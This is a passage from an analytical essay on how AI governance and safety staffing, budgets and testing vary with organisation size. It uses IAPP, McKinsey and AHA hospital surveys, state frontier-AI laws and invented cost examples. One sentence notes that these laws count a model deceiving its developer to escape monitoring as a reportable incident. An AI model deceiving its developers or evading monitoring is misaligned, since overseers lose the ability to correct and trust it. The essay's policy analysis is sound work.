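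In smaller organisations, the person in charge of AI governance tends to report to a top executive. Organisations with 100 to 999 employees made up 20% of respondents, but 32% of the cases where that person ultimately reported to the chief executive and 41% of the cases where it was the chief financial officer. This doesn't necessarily show that they give AI governance priority, because in a firm of 200 people the chain of command is short for everybody. The IAPP also found that programmes were generally less developed when the most senior AI governance person was a top executive. In those cases, the executive probably had the job because there was nobody else to do it.

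Budgets follow the same pattern, although the IAPP's table of budgets by headcount contains a mistake. Its columns for the smallest budgets (under $100,000) and the largest (over $5 million) are identical, so at least one must be wrong. The columns in between look more plausible. In those, no organisation with a budget of $100,000 to $4.9 million had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 85% of those with $1 million to $4.9 million had more than 80,000. I would use the table only as rough support for the other evidence.

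Respondents' opinions of their budgets are more reliable. Overall, 64% thought their budget was too small for the organisation's obligations and objectives, and 18% thought it was sufficient. Only 12% of those with less than $100,000 thought it was sufficient, compared with 62% of those with more than $5 million. Where the privacy department led the work, 66% had less than $100,000, which would barely pay for one experienced specialist in the United States.

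### Governance committees

An AI governance committee is a group of people from different departments who decide on policies and difficult cases. In the IAPP survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation had one. The share was 49% among organisations working on AI governance and 5% among the rest. Committees that discuss AI alongside other topics were included, so a data protection committee that discussed AI twice a year would count.

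Committees were more common in organisations that expected to need more people. Of those that expected to need one to ten, 36% had a committee, against 69% of those that expected to need 11 to 20 and 87% of those that expected to need 21 to 30. The IAPP published no figures by headcount, but it notes that having a committee is a sign of a mature programme in a larger company and might be irrelevant in a smaller one. This seems right, because a committee gets the lawyers to talk to the engineers before a project goes ahead, and in the invented clinic group the practice manager would be its only member.

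The IAPP also claims that an effective committee reduces the problems organisations have with AI. Its evidence is that respondents who complained of an unclear mandate or a board that did not understand AI were less likely to have a committee. But the cause could just as well run the other way, because a board that understands AI is more likely to set up a committee. Large companies may also tend to have both a committee and a better-informed board.

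A committee also adds few working hours because its members have other main jobs. They can approve or stop a project at a monthly meeting, but they cannot test it there. A company with a committee of 12 senior managers may have no dedicated safety staff.

### How Mastercard and TELUS organise the work

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* includes case studies that seven companies provided. The case studies describe how the companies intend their AI governance to work, and outsiders cannot easily check how closely the companies follow these descriptions in practice.

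Mastercard's AI governance grew out of its privacy and data strategy departments. They had worked together for almost five years, starting with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), before the company combined them into one central AI governance programme in 2022. Its core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. Every department has to put its AI projects through the team's risk assessment, and the team concentrates on projects that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. It calls in other specialists, such as an intellectual property lawyer, when a project needs them. Potentially high-risk projects go to an AI and Data Council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. The core team and the council then advise the department on what it has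 to do to reduce the risk.

Mastercard says its core AI governance team is small but can cover a lot because it can draw on experts across the company. Counting only the core team would therefore understate how much AI governance work the company does. For example, an intellectual property lawyer may spend three days a year on AI projects without being counted as AI governance staff.

TELUS, the Canadian telecommunications company that lets any employee join its testing team, spreads the work more widely. When generative AI tools became available to the public, its Data & Trust Office wrote policies and training courses for staff. It later worked with the technology department on a platform where employees can use approved tools, including models from outside suppliers, while TELUS keeps control of the data. Executives in each part of the company appoint data stewards, who receive special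 training, help colleagues submit impact assessments and advise them on which datasets they can use. A "Responsible AI Squad" of engineers, policy staff and risk staff began as an informal gathering and now meets monthly to review new uses of AI.

Giving governance work to staff within departments has one clear advantage over a central office, because a data steward in customer service knows what customers ask. But much of the work then depends on people whose managers judge them mainly on something else, so an impact assessment may be delayed if customer service has a bad quarter.

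Randstad is an international recruitment company, and EU law treats AI systems that select job applicants as high-risk, so it has more reason than most companies to take AI governance seriously. Its legal and data protection department runs AI governance with the data ethics staff, and there is no separate department for it. The company has freed some employees from other tasks to form a working group. A steering committee makes the main decisions, and a separate advisory board considers ethical questions.

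Randstad's AI governance programme moved closer to privacy and compliance partly by accident. It used to be closer to the IT department and shifted gradually after a chief technology officer left. All three companies started by giving more work to an existing legal, privacy or data department, as did IBM in another of the case studies. A small firm without such a department cannot start this way.

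### Privacy staff with a second job

Very few organisations in the IAPP survey had a department devoted to AI governance. The privacy department had the main responsibility in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. A further 57% of respondents expected the privacy department to take on more AI governance work soon, so in 79% of organisations it either led the work or was expected to do more of it. The survey probably exaggerates this share because its respondents were privacy professionals.

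The IAPP's privacy research shows the same shift among employees. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy et al., 2024) found that 80% of respondents had received at least one responsibility beyond their privacy job, and 68% of those had taken on AI governance, which works out to about 54% of all respondents. Similarly, 55% of privacy professionals worked in departments with AI governance duties. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had additional responsibility for AI governance. These figures probably come from the same annual survey as the AI governance report, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

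Companies choose privacy staff for AI governance partly because they can reuse existing privacy procedures. Joe Jones, the IAPP's research director, said in an interview published by Treasury & Risk (2025) that companies adapt the impact assessment required by EU privacy law to carry out the fundamental rights assessment in the AI Act. They also reuse their privacy notices to tell customers how AI systems work. An earlier IAPP study, *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, cites a survey in which more than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance built it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

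Such an assessment would have helped the invented clinic group only in part. It covers which personal data the chatbot collects, who can see them and how long the clinics keep them, but it would probably not have revealed that the chatbot offers a woman with chest pain an appointment on Thursday. Privacy specialists know how to write rules and keep records, and many have handled data breaches, which is useful preparation for AI incidents. However, testing whether a system gives safe answers requires different skills. In the IAPP survey, 49% of respondents named a lack of understanding of AI and its underlying technologies as a challenge for their organisation.

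The IAPP nevertheless concludes that the privacy department and the ethics and compliance department are probably the best places for AI governance. It bases this on how confident respondents were that their organisation could comply with the AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The share was 67% where privacy led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance led and 36% where IT did.

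There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion. Many respondents were privacy professionals judging their own department. Organisations where ethics and compliance led had an average of 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample, so their confidence may come from their size. Organisations where IT led were less likely to use AI, so their respondents may be unsure about the law simply because they have not yet had to comply with it. Confidence in complying with the AI Act also does not show that an organisation's AI systems are safe. For example, a chatbot that books appointments could meet every legal requirement and still send patients to the wrong clinic.

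Privacy departments are also losing staff while they take on this work. ISACA (2026), an association of professionals in IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and reported a median privacy team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. Half of the respondents expected a smaller privacy budget in the next 12 months, and 22% expected a larger one. Respondents more often described technical roles, which are needed to test AI systems, as understaffed (47%) than legal and compliance roles (37%).

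The fall from eight to five in one year is steep, and a different mix of respondents may explain some of it. ISACA's members also differ from the IAPP's, so the two surveys cannot show that the same teams shrank and took on AI work. But the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* also gives privacy departments cause for concern. It put the median privacy budget at $375,000 for the third year in a row, while prices and duties increased.

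### Figures up to 2026

A more recent and widely quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, which lists among its highlights that AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) repeated the figure in the IAPP column *A view from DC* as evidence that the profession is maturing quickly.

In the chart in the same chapter of the AI Index, however, the share of organisations that gave the main responsibility for AI governance to a dedicated role rose from 14% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, a relative increase of roughly 21%. The 17% in the highlight is probably the 2025 level, mistaken for a growth rate. Neither number measures how many AI governance jobs there are, so the share would not change if a company replaced one AI governance manager with a team of 30.

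The data come from a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey carried out with Stanford HAI. About 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* covers the previous round, which had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries. Even if both samples were random, chance alone could produce a rise from 14% to 17% in samples of these sizes.

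Other changes are too large to explain that way. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the share with no department mainly responsible for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. The share that gave risk and compliance departments the main responsibility rose the most, from 13% to 19%, while information security remained the most common choice at 21%. Existing departments thus took on more of the new responsibility than dedicated AI staff did, which is consistent with the IAPP's earlier results.

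The 11% is probably too low for companies in general, because McKinsey surveyed only people with direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Companies with no such person were left out, and they are the most likely to have no policy. The survey also excluded China.

McKinsey scored each organisation's responsible AI practices from 1 (basic practices developed) to 4 (a comprehensive programme fully running), and the average was 2.3. Organisations that gave clear responsibility to an AI governance role or to their internal audit and ethics staff averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly responsible. If the second group is the 5% with no responsible department, it contains only about 25 organisations. The difference may also partly reflect spending, because organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible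 AI scored much higher.

Smaller companies cannot afford to invest as much in responsible AI as the largest ones. In the AI Index, 40% of companies with revenue below $1 billion expected to invest less than $1 million, and another 40% expected to invest between $1 million and $5 million. Among companies with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more. A smaller company may still invest a larger share of its revenue. An investment of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, while $25 million is less than 0.1% for one that earns $30 billion. But the $1 million has to pay for legal advice and software as well as staff.

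*Responsible AI in Practice* (AI Company Data Initiative, 2026), a much larger study of almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, confirms the general direction but gives no comparable staffing figures. It concludes that many companies are experimenting with AI faster than they are formalising accountability, skills and oversight. The IAPP surveyed its members again between April and June 2025 and received more than 600 responses, but *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) leaves team sizes and budgets for separate publications. The calculation by size therefore still describes spring 2024, and many small organisations have probably started using AI since then.

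Local governments are even harder to place, because the IAPP's headcount table does not separate public bodies from companies. A town council with 300 employees falls into the same row as a software firm with 300, and the 64% in that row is a poor estimate for either. The council may at least have someone who can take on the work. EU privacy law requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, and Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that about 70% of respondents in European organisations had one, against 40% in organisations with headquarters in North America. The law also allows several authorities to share an officer, so a small council may get a few hours of the officer's time each week.

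## Why safety staff gather in large organisations

In the IAPP survey, 46% of the smallest organisations were working on AI governance, compared with 94% of the largest. Cost explains much of the difference. An organisation pays a specialist the same salary whether she looks after one AI system or fifty, so the cost per system falls as the number of systems grows.

### The cost of one specialist

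As a hypothetical example, suppose a specialist costs $250,000 a year. Each of the firm's AI systems has a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs the firm $500,000, and the specialist's testing halves that chance. This cuts the expected loss on each system from $10,000 a year to $5,000, so her post pays for itself at 50 systems.

| AI systems in the firm | Expected saving per year | Saving minus cost | Specialist's working days per system |
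|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | -$240,000 | 110 |
| 10 | $50,000 | -$200,000 | 22 |
| 50 | $250,000 | $0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | $1,000,000 | +$750,000 | 1.1 |

A firm with two systems would spend $250,000 on a specialist to save $10,000. Twenty-five such firms, with 50 systems between them, could share one specialist at $10,000 each and just break even. Each firm would get just under nine of her 220 working days a year. If she needed two of those days to catch up on changes at the firm since her last visit, almost a quarter of the fee would pay for knowledge that a permanent employee learns through ordinary work. Somebody would also have to bring the firms together and decide which one she helps first when two have an incident in the same week.

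The last column of the table shows a weak point in the argument. Four or five days may be enough to test a booking chatbot, but probably not a system that decides on loans. If a proper test took 11 days, one specialist could cover only 20 systems and save $100,000, so the post would lose money in a firm of any size. A large firm's advantage therefore depends on work it can reuse across systems, such as a collection of difficult test messages or a program that replays old conversations after every update. A company with 200 similar chatbots gains much more from this than one with 200 unrelated systems.

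Large firms may also lose more from each failure. If a chatbot serves so many customers that a failure would cost $5 million, the specialist saves $50,000 a year on that system alone, and the savings from five such systems cover her cost.

### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation includes only the firm's own losses. When the hypothetical clinic group's chatbot offered a woman with chest pain an appointment on Thursday, she faced the greatest risk, and the clinic group might never have paid anything for it.

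Suppose that each failure also costs people outside the firm $2 million, which the firm does not have to pay. Testing then prevents an expected loss of $25,000 a year on each system, only $5,000 of which would fall on the firm. Counting everybody's losses, the specialist is worth her cost from 10 systems upwards. A firm with 30 systems would lose $100,000 a year by hiring her, while people outside it would gain $600,000. On these numbers, every firm with 10 to 49 systems has a financial reason not to hire a specialist whom the public would want it to hire. A firm with two systems still would not need its own specialist, but five such firms could justify sharing one, compared with 25 if only the firms' own losses counted.

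Courts can close part of the gap by making the firm pay damages, but nobody can collect more than the firm owns. If a firm has $100,000 in assets, its owners lose at most that amount, however much harm the failure does. Halving a 2% annual chance of losing $100,000 is worth only $1,000 a year. This limit weakens the incentive to spend on safety most in small firms. But the owner of a small business may fear a loss that would close it far more than the expected cost suggests, and may pay well over $5,000 a year to avoid it, while a large company could absorb the same loss.

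### A small pool of specialists

Even a firm that has decided to hire may find nobody suitable. In the survey behind the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 31% of respondents named a shortage of qualified AI professionals as a challenge, according to a chart, though the summary gives 23.5% for what looks like the same answer. Either way, more respondents named budget constraints (32%), and more still said they had too few resources for their work (37%). The survey may understate the shortage for small firms, because an organisation notices it only when it tries to hire.

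Small firms are also looking for a rarer kind of person, because a firm with money for only one post wants somebody who can both write its policies and test its systems by attacking them. The IAPP expects red-teaming to become a more necessary skill for governance staff. Nobody else at the firm could check this person's work or cover her holidays, and if she left, the firm would lose most of what she knew about its systems.

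Pay makes it harder for small employers to compete. OpenAI advertised the post of head of preparedness at $555,000 and filled it with somebody from Anthropic. At that salary, the specialist in the invented example would have to cover 111 systems to pay for herself. This was a senior post at one of the richest AI companies, so the salary is a poor guide to what a clinic group would pay a tester, but it shows what people at the top of the field can earn without considering a small employer.

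Very few people work in AI safety compared with the number of firms that use AI. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents. If each of them did nothing but serve 25 small firms, they would cover 27,500 firms, a small fraction of the businesses in any large country. This is only an indication of scale, because most of them do research or policy work that small firms don't need. Software testers and security staff could learn much of what small firms do need, so the shortage is easier to reduce in routine testing than in research.

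Legislators have also had to allow for a lack of specialists. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to have outside auditors check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this requirement would not start until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law contains no such requirement.

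### Customers and insurers that ask for proof

The invented calculation includes only the losses a specialist prevents, but she can also help to win contracts. Suppose a hospital chain will buy the 25-person product company's chatbot only if the company can document its tests, and the contract would bring in $130,000 a year in profit. That would cover half the cost of a specialist, while the reduced risk of failure on one chatbot is worth $5,000. A company of the same size that sells only to small clinics, which never ask about tests, doesn't have this reason to hire a specialist.

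Large customers may pass on legal requirements in this way. *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, says that the state's law on advanced AI will not regulate most companies directly, but may affect them when customers and partners check their suppliers. This is a prediction, and the law has not yet taken effect.

Insurers could have a similar influence if they charged less to cover tested systems. In the invented example, an insurer that priced exactly by risk would lower the premium by $5,000 for each tested system. The post would still pay for itself at 50 systems, but the saving would no longer be uncertain. If the insurer charged the same with or without testing, the firm would save nothing by testing, and insurance would weaken its reason to hire a specialist.

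Some evidence on the influence of larger partners comes from *Ethical AI Development* (2022), for which Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups around the world from January to March 2021. They contacted 3,790 firms and received 225 replies, a response rate of 6%. On average, the firms were about four years old and had 36 employees. The researchers asked whether the firms had ethical AI principles, which often cover bias in data and algorithms, and whether they had ever lost anything because of them.

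Of the firms in the main analysis, 58% had such principles. Firms that shared data with a high-technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have them than firms that did not, after adjusting for size, location and differences in which firms responded. The firms that shared data were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles and 15 points more likely to have stopped using some training data.

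Bessen and colleagues suggest that technology companies may prefer to share data with careful start-ups to limit their own liability, or may teach start-ups through their programmes for young firms. They cannot rule out that start-ups with principles are more likely to look for such partners. Having principles helps a start-up get data if technology companies choose careful partners, but the companies may have had no influence on the start-ups that sought them out.

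About 75% of firms with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller firms. These shares must come from a different set of firms than the overall 58%, which would otherwise fall between them. Once Bessen and colleagues accounted for data-sharing, firms with ten employees or fewer were about as likely to have principles as larger ones. The estimated difference was 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so size could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

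Funding did not clearly make start-ups more likely to adopt principles either. According to the paper's abstract, start-ups with funding from institutional investors were more likely to adopt them, but in the main results they were 25 points less likely. The abstract's claim seems to depend on firms that had both early funding and institutional investors. Adding up the paper's estimates, even these firms were about 16 points less likely to have principles than firms with neither. Fewer than 20 firms had institutional investors, so neither result is strong.

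The survey measures principles, not staff, and a founder can drop a biased dataset without employing anyone to identify the bias. Bessen and colleagues asked only firms with principles about the effects of having them, and the published counts imply that about 40% of these firms had turned down business, 35% had dropped data and 11% had dismissed an employee. By the firms' own account, then, the principles had some practical effect. About 35% of all firms had sought expert advice, and a conference version of the study by Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, found this more common among firms with ethics policies. Some start-ups thus seem to buy expertise by the hour, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

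All these shares are uncertain because the response rate was low, and start-ups that had never thought about ethics probably ignored the survey. *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024) reports a larger sample, with 376 responses from 4,593 firms, and finds that 59% had principles. That is almost the same share, but it is uncertain for the same reason, since only 8% of firms responded. In that sample, 48% of firms shared data with some partner, but only 15% shared data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so any influence partners have doesn't come only from the three largest cloud companies.

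### Size thresholds in three state laws

Some laws also require more of large companies than of small ones. In the United States, the clearest examples are the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced AI models, which all use the thresholds of California's SB 53. They cover any "frontier developer" that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but their most demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million.

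Falcon Rappaport & Berkman describe an earlier version of New York's bill that covered models above 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The amended bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has neither provision.

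The Illinois law takes a similar approach to California's. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table compares what the three laws require above and below the revenue threshold.

| Duty of a frontier developer | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
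|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York and Illinois |
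| Have an independent auditor check compliance every year | No | Illinois |

Nearly all the duties that require specialist knowledge apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. An employee with no background in safety can list a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but assessing whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon takes experts. The exception is incident reporting, which also applies below the threshold and requires specialist knowledge because a developer has to recognise an incident before it can report one. The laws define incidents narrowly, but one type is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which a small team could easily miss.

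New York and Illinois can fine only large frontier developers for missing documents and unreported incidents, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers in both states also have a duty to report, but they do not face those fines if they fail to.

The audits in Illinois could also move specialists between employers. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version that Pritzker signed, starts the audits in 2028. Under this text, an auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must also assess whether the developer has given senior staff real power over safety. Some of the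 people who can do this work will presumably have to leave a developer first.

These laws cannot have created the safety teams at the largest developers, because the teams came first. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. The laws may make existing teams harder to close, since a company that must follow a published framework needs somebody to carry it out. They do not explain why banks have more governance staff than clinics, because neither trains models of this size.

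### Arguments over thresholds

The main argument for thresholds is that a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose that writing a framework, assessing risks and reporting them costs a developer $3 million a year, another invented figure. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 15% for one that earns $20 million. The small company might give up and lose its customers to a large competitor. This is a stated reason for SB 53's design, which is meant to alert the public to serious risks while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Bessen and colleagues cite research on privacy law that raises a similar concern that rules reducing the data available to firms can hurt small ones most, because they need data to develop products and grow.

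Thresholds based on revenue and computing power are also practical, because a company knows its revenue and, before it starts training, roughly how much computing power it plans to use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, considering how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. A threshold based on how dangerous a model is would do badly on all three, since nobody knows how dangerous a model is until somebody has tested it.

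The main objection to the revenue threshold is that risk comes from what a system can do and how people use it, which does not depend on the company's revenue. If two companies train equally capable models, and one earns $490 million while the other earns $510 million, only the second has to publish its risk assessments. Counting affiliates' revenue still leaves out an independent laboratory with a powerful model and few customers. The compute threshold is easier to defend, because more computing power tends to produce more capable models and so is somewhat related to the catastrophic risks that these laws address, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

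The objection may soon become stronger. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold leaves out hardly anyone while only the richest companies can afford such training, but it could leave out many developers if there are 200 such models. Lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

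### Colorado's law without a small-business exemption

The objection that risk does not depend on size is stronger for ordinary uses of AI. A 25-person company whose software ranks job applicants for hundreds of employers can affect more people than a large company that uses AI to sort its invoices. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have exempted small deployers from parts of it, but the state replaced the law before it took effect. According to Alston & Bird, the new law, SB 26-189, has no exemption for small-business deployers.

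The new law covers technology that materially influences decisions about, for example, jobs, loans, housing or healthcare. A deployer must tell people that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against somebody, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. On request, the deployer must also offer a review by a trained person with the authority to overrule the system, to the extent commercially reasonable. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

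The invented clinic group's booking chatbot would probably fall outside this law, since it only assigns appointment times. If the chatbot started deciding which patients a doctor sees this week, the law might well apply, and the group would need a trained reviewer, who could be a doctor. Colorado's approach is workable for small firms partly because it requires less specialist work than the 2024 law did. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the state dropped, including the deployer's risk management programme and its annual impact assessment.

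The change also removed one reason to employ testers. The 2024 law gave companies a legal defence if they followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk and had found and fixed violations through red-teaming, user feedback or internal review. This would have made specialists more valuable to small firms, because their work would have protected the firms in court as well as against failures. The new law places duties on more small firms but doesn't give them this defence for testing their systems.

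The US Chamber of Commerce objects that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules on automated decision-making would cost businesses, and it asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but an estimate would help show whether a company of 25 people can meet them with its existing staff. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement, according to Jones Walker.

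Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, most duties depend on what a system does, but small firms get some relief. The maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A firm with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000 for such a violation. It may also submit its technical documentation in a simplified form. These concessions reduce fines and paperwork for small firms, but they do not provide anyone who can test the system.

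The start-up survey offers some indirect evidence that a law without a size threshold can build expertise in small firms. Start-ups with experience of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, were about 24 percentage points more likely to have AI principles, and 18 points more likely to have dropped training data because of those principles. Bessen and colleagues counted a firm as experienced if it had created a position for GDPR compliance, reassigned resources to it or deleted data because of it. So some of these firms had already appointed somebody to handle data responsibly before they wrote their AI principles.

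This is only a correlation, and the firms that took the GDPR seriously may have been more conscientious from the start. The estimates for GDPR experience and data-sharing come from separate models, so one cannot add the two effects. Each model explains only about 3% of the variation between firms. Still, the result matches what happened in larger companies, where privacy staff also took on AI governance.

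### Small organisations full of specialists, and large ones that cut them

Safety specialists do not work only where there are many AI systems. The forum post that counted safety staff lists 68 active organisations doing technical safety work. The 65 other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have about eight full-time equivalents each on average. Many of them are nonprofits or research groups that run few AI systems of their own.

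The arithmetic of the invented example also applies to small organisations whose product is safety work, except that they spread its cost over everyone who uses their results. A nonprofit with eight employees that publishes a free test for chatbots may serve thousands of companies, while its donors pay the salaries. The same reasoning applies to a small company that sells audits. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* also notes that larger organisations generally use AI more, but that some small companies whose main business is AI are exceptions. A 25-person company of this kind might have good reason to employ a specialist, whereas an accounting firm of the same size would not.

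Cost is a weaker explanation when a large company closes a safety team, because the company can easily pay the salaries. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, salaries were probably a small part of what the team needed, because its research also required computing power that product teams could have used.

Specialists can also cost a company money by doing their job well. In another invented example, a product earns $100 million a year, and a tester finds a fault that delays its launch by one week. The delay costs about $2 million in revenue, nearly eight times her salary. The cost of a delay grows with the size of the business, but the salary does not. A very large company can therefore afford as many specialists as it wants and still have a strong financial reason to overrule them. This may be why some former staff of AI developers told Olson they had rarely seen a company hold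 back a model over safety concerns.

A company that closes a team may also see no harm for some time. Consider the firm with 50 systems, each with a 2% chance of failure per year without a specialist and a 1% chance with one. If the failures are independent, the firm has about a 60% chance of a year without any failure while it employs the specialist. A manager who cuts the post to save $250,000 still has about a 36% chance of a first year without any failure.

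## How hospitals of different sizes test their AI

If testing has a large fixed cost, small organisations will probably test less than large ones. US hospitals are a rare case where this can be checked, because one national survey covers their size, their ownership, the AI they use and whether they have tested it on their own patients. Surveys of other industries mostly count staff, policies and committees, and a company can have all three without testing its AI.

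### The survey and its three tests

The American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade group, adds an information technology supplement to its annual survey. It sends the supplement to the chief executive of every US hospital, member or not, and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. The 2024 survey ran from April to September, and 2,253 non-federal general hospitals answered, a response rate of 51%. The US health department, which funds the supplement, published the results on AI testing in September 2025.

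To make up for the missing half, the department gave more weight to answers from types of hospital that responded less often. If one in four hospitals of some type answered, each answer would count as four. The weights account for size, ownership, region and a few other characteristics. They cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because their IT managers were too busy, if those managers were also too busy to test AI.

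The questions about testing concern predictive AI, which calculates how likely something is to happen, such as a patient falling seriously ill or missing an appointment. The AHA asks what share of these models the hospital has evaluated for accuracy, for bias and after deployment. An accuracy test measures, for example, how often the model flagged patients who became ill and how often it flagged patients who didn't. A bias test compares such figures between groups of patients, for instance to see whether false alarms are more common for one race than another. A test after deployment checks whether the model still works once staff are using it.

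### Size, ownership and records system

The table gives the results for 2024. The last three columns include only hospitals that use predictive AI, and show how many tested all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Tests after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Medium (100 to 399 beds) | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
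| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Records system from Epic | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Records system from another company | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Small hospitals test their AI less than large ones, but the gap in testing for accuracy is only nine percentage points, and medium-sized hospitals do as well as large ones. The gap is 35 points between independent hospitals and members of a group, and 28 points between customers of Epic, which sells the most widely used electronic records system, and customers of other companies.

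Independent hospitals were about as likely as hospitals in groups to use predictive AI without having tested the accuracy of most of their models. Out of 100 independent hospitals, 37 used predictive AI, and about 22 of those 37 had not tested most of their models. Out of 100 hospitals in groups, 86 used it, and about 21 of those 86 had not tested most of their models. The overall shares were similar because fewer independent hospitals used predictive AI, but those that did were less likely to have tested most of it.

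The gap in testing between group and independent hospitals widened from 2023 to 2024. Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in group hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% in independent ones. The rise is too large to be chance, but the fall may be, since only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, giving a margin of error of about seven points. The share of independent hospitals using predictive AI also grew from 31% to 37%, and the new users may not have had time to test their tools.

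### Why group membership matters more than beds

A group can test a model once and use the result in all its hospitals. Suppose that testing a model takes a specialist 11 days. For a group of 20 hospitals with 50 beds each, that is about half a day per hospital, whereas an independent hospital with 50 beds needs all 11 days. The survey would classify all 21 hospitals as small, so much of this difference is lost in its average for small hospitals.

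The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, because it refers to evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system". If a group tests a model on patients at its largest city hospital, its rural hospitals can truthfully answer yes, even if nobody has checked whether the model works for their own patients, who may be older and sicker. An independent hospital can answer yes only if the model was tested on its own patients.

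Hospitals in the same chain may also give the same answers. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported testing their AI for accuracy, 83% for bias and 81% after deployment, while every other type of hospital tested for bias much less often than for accuracy. If a few chains own most of the for-profit hospitals and each chain has one IT office that fills in the survey, a handful of people may have given the 222 for-profit responses. The percentages would then be much less certain than a sample of 222 suggests.

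The records system probably matters because hospitals buy much of their AI from the company that supplies it. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it this way. These models use data that the hospital already stores in the right form, which should make it easier to compare predictions with patients' outcomes. But Epic's customers may also have more money and IT staff than other hospitals. The health department published no table that combines the records system with group membership, but the 35 points and the 28 points probably overlap a good deal.

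An analysis of the 2023 survey also links testing to money and technical skill. Paige Nong led the study, which was published in *Health Affairs* and summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test on their own data if they had high operating margins, belonged to a group or built their own models.

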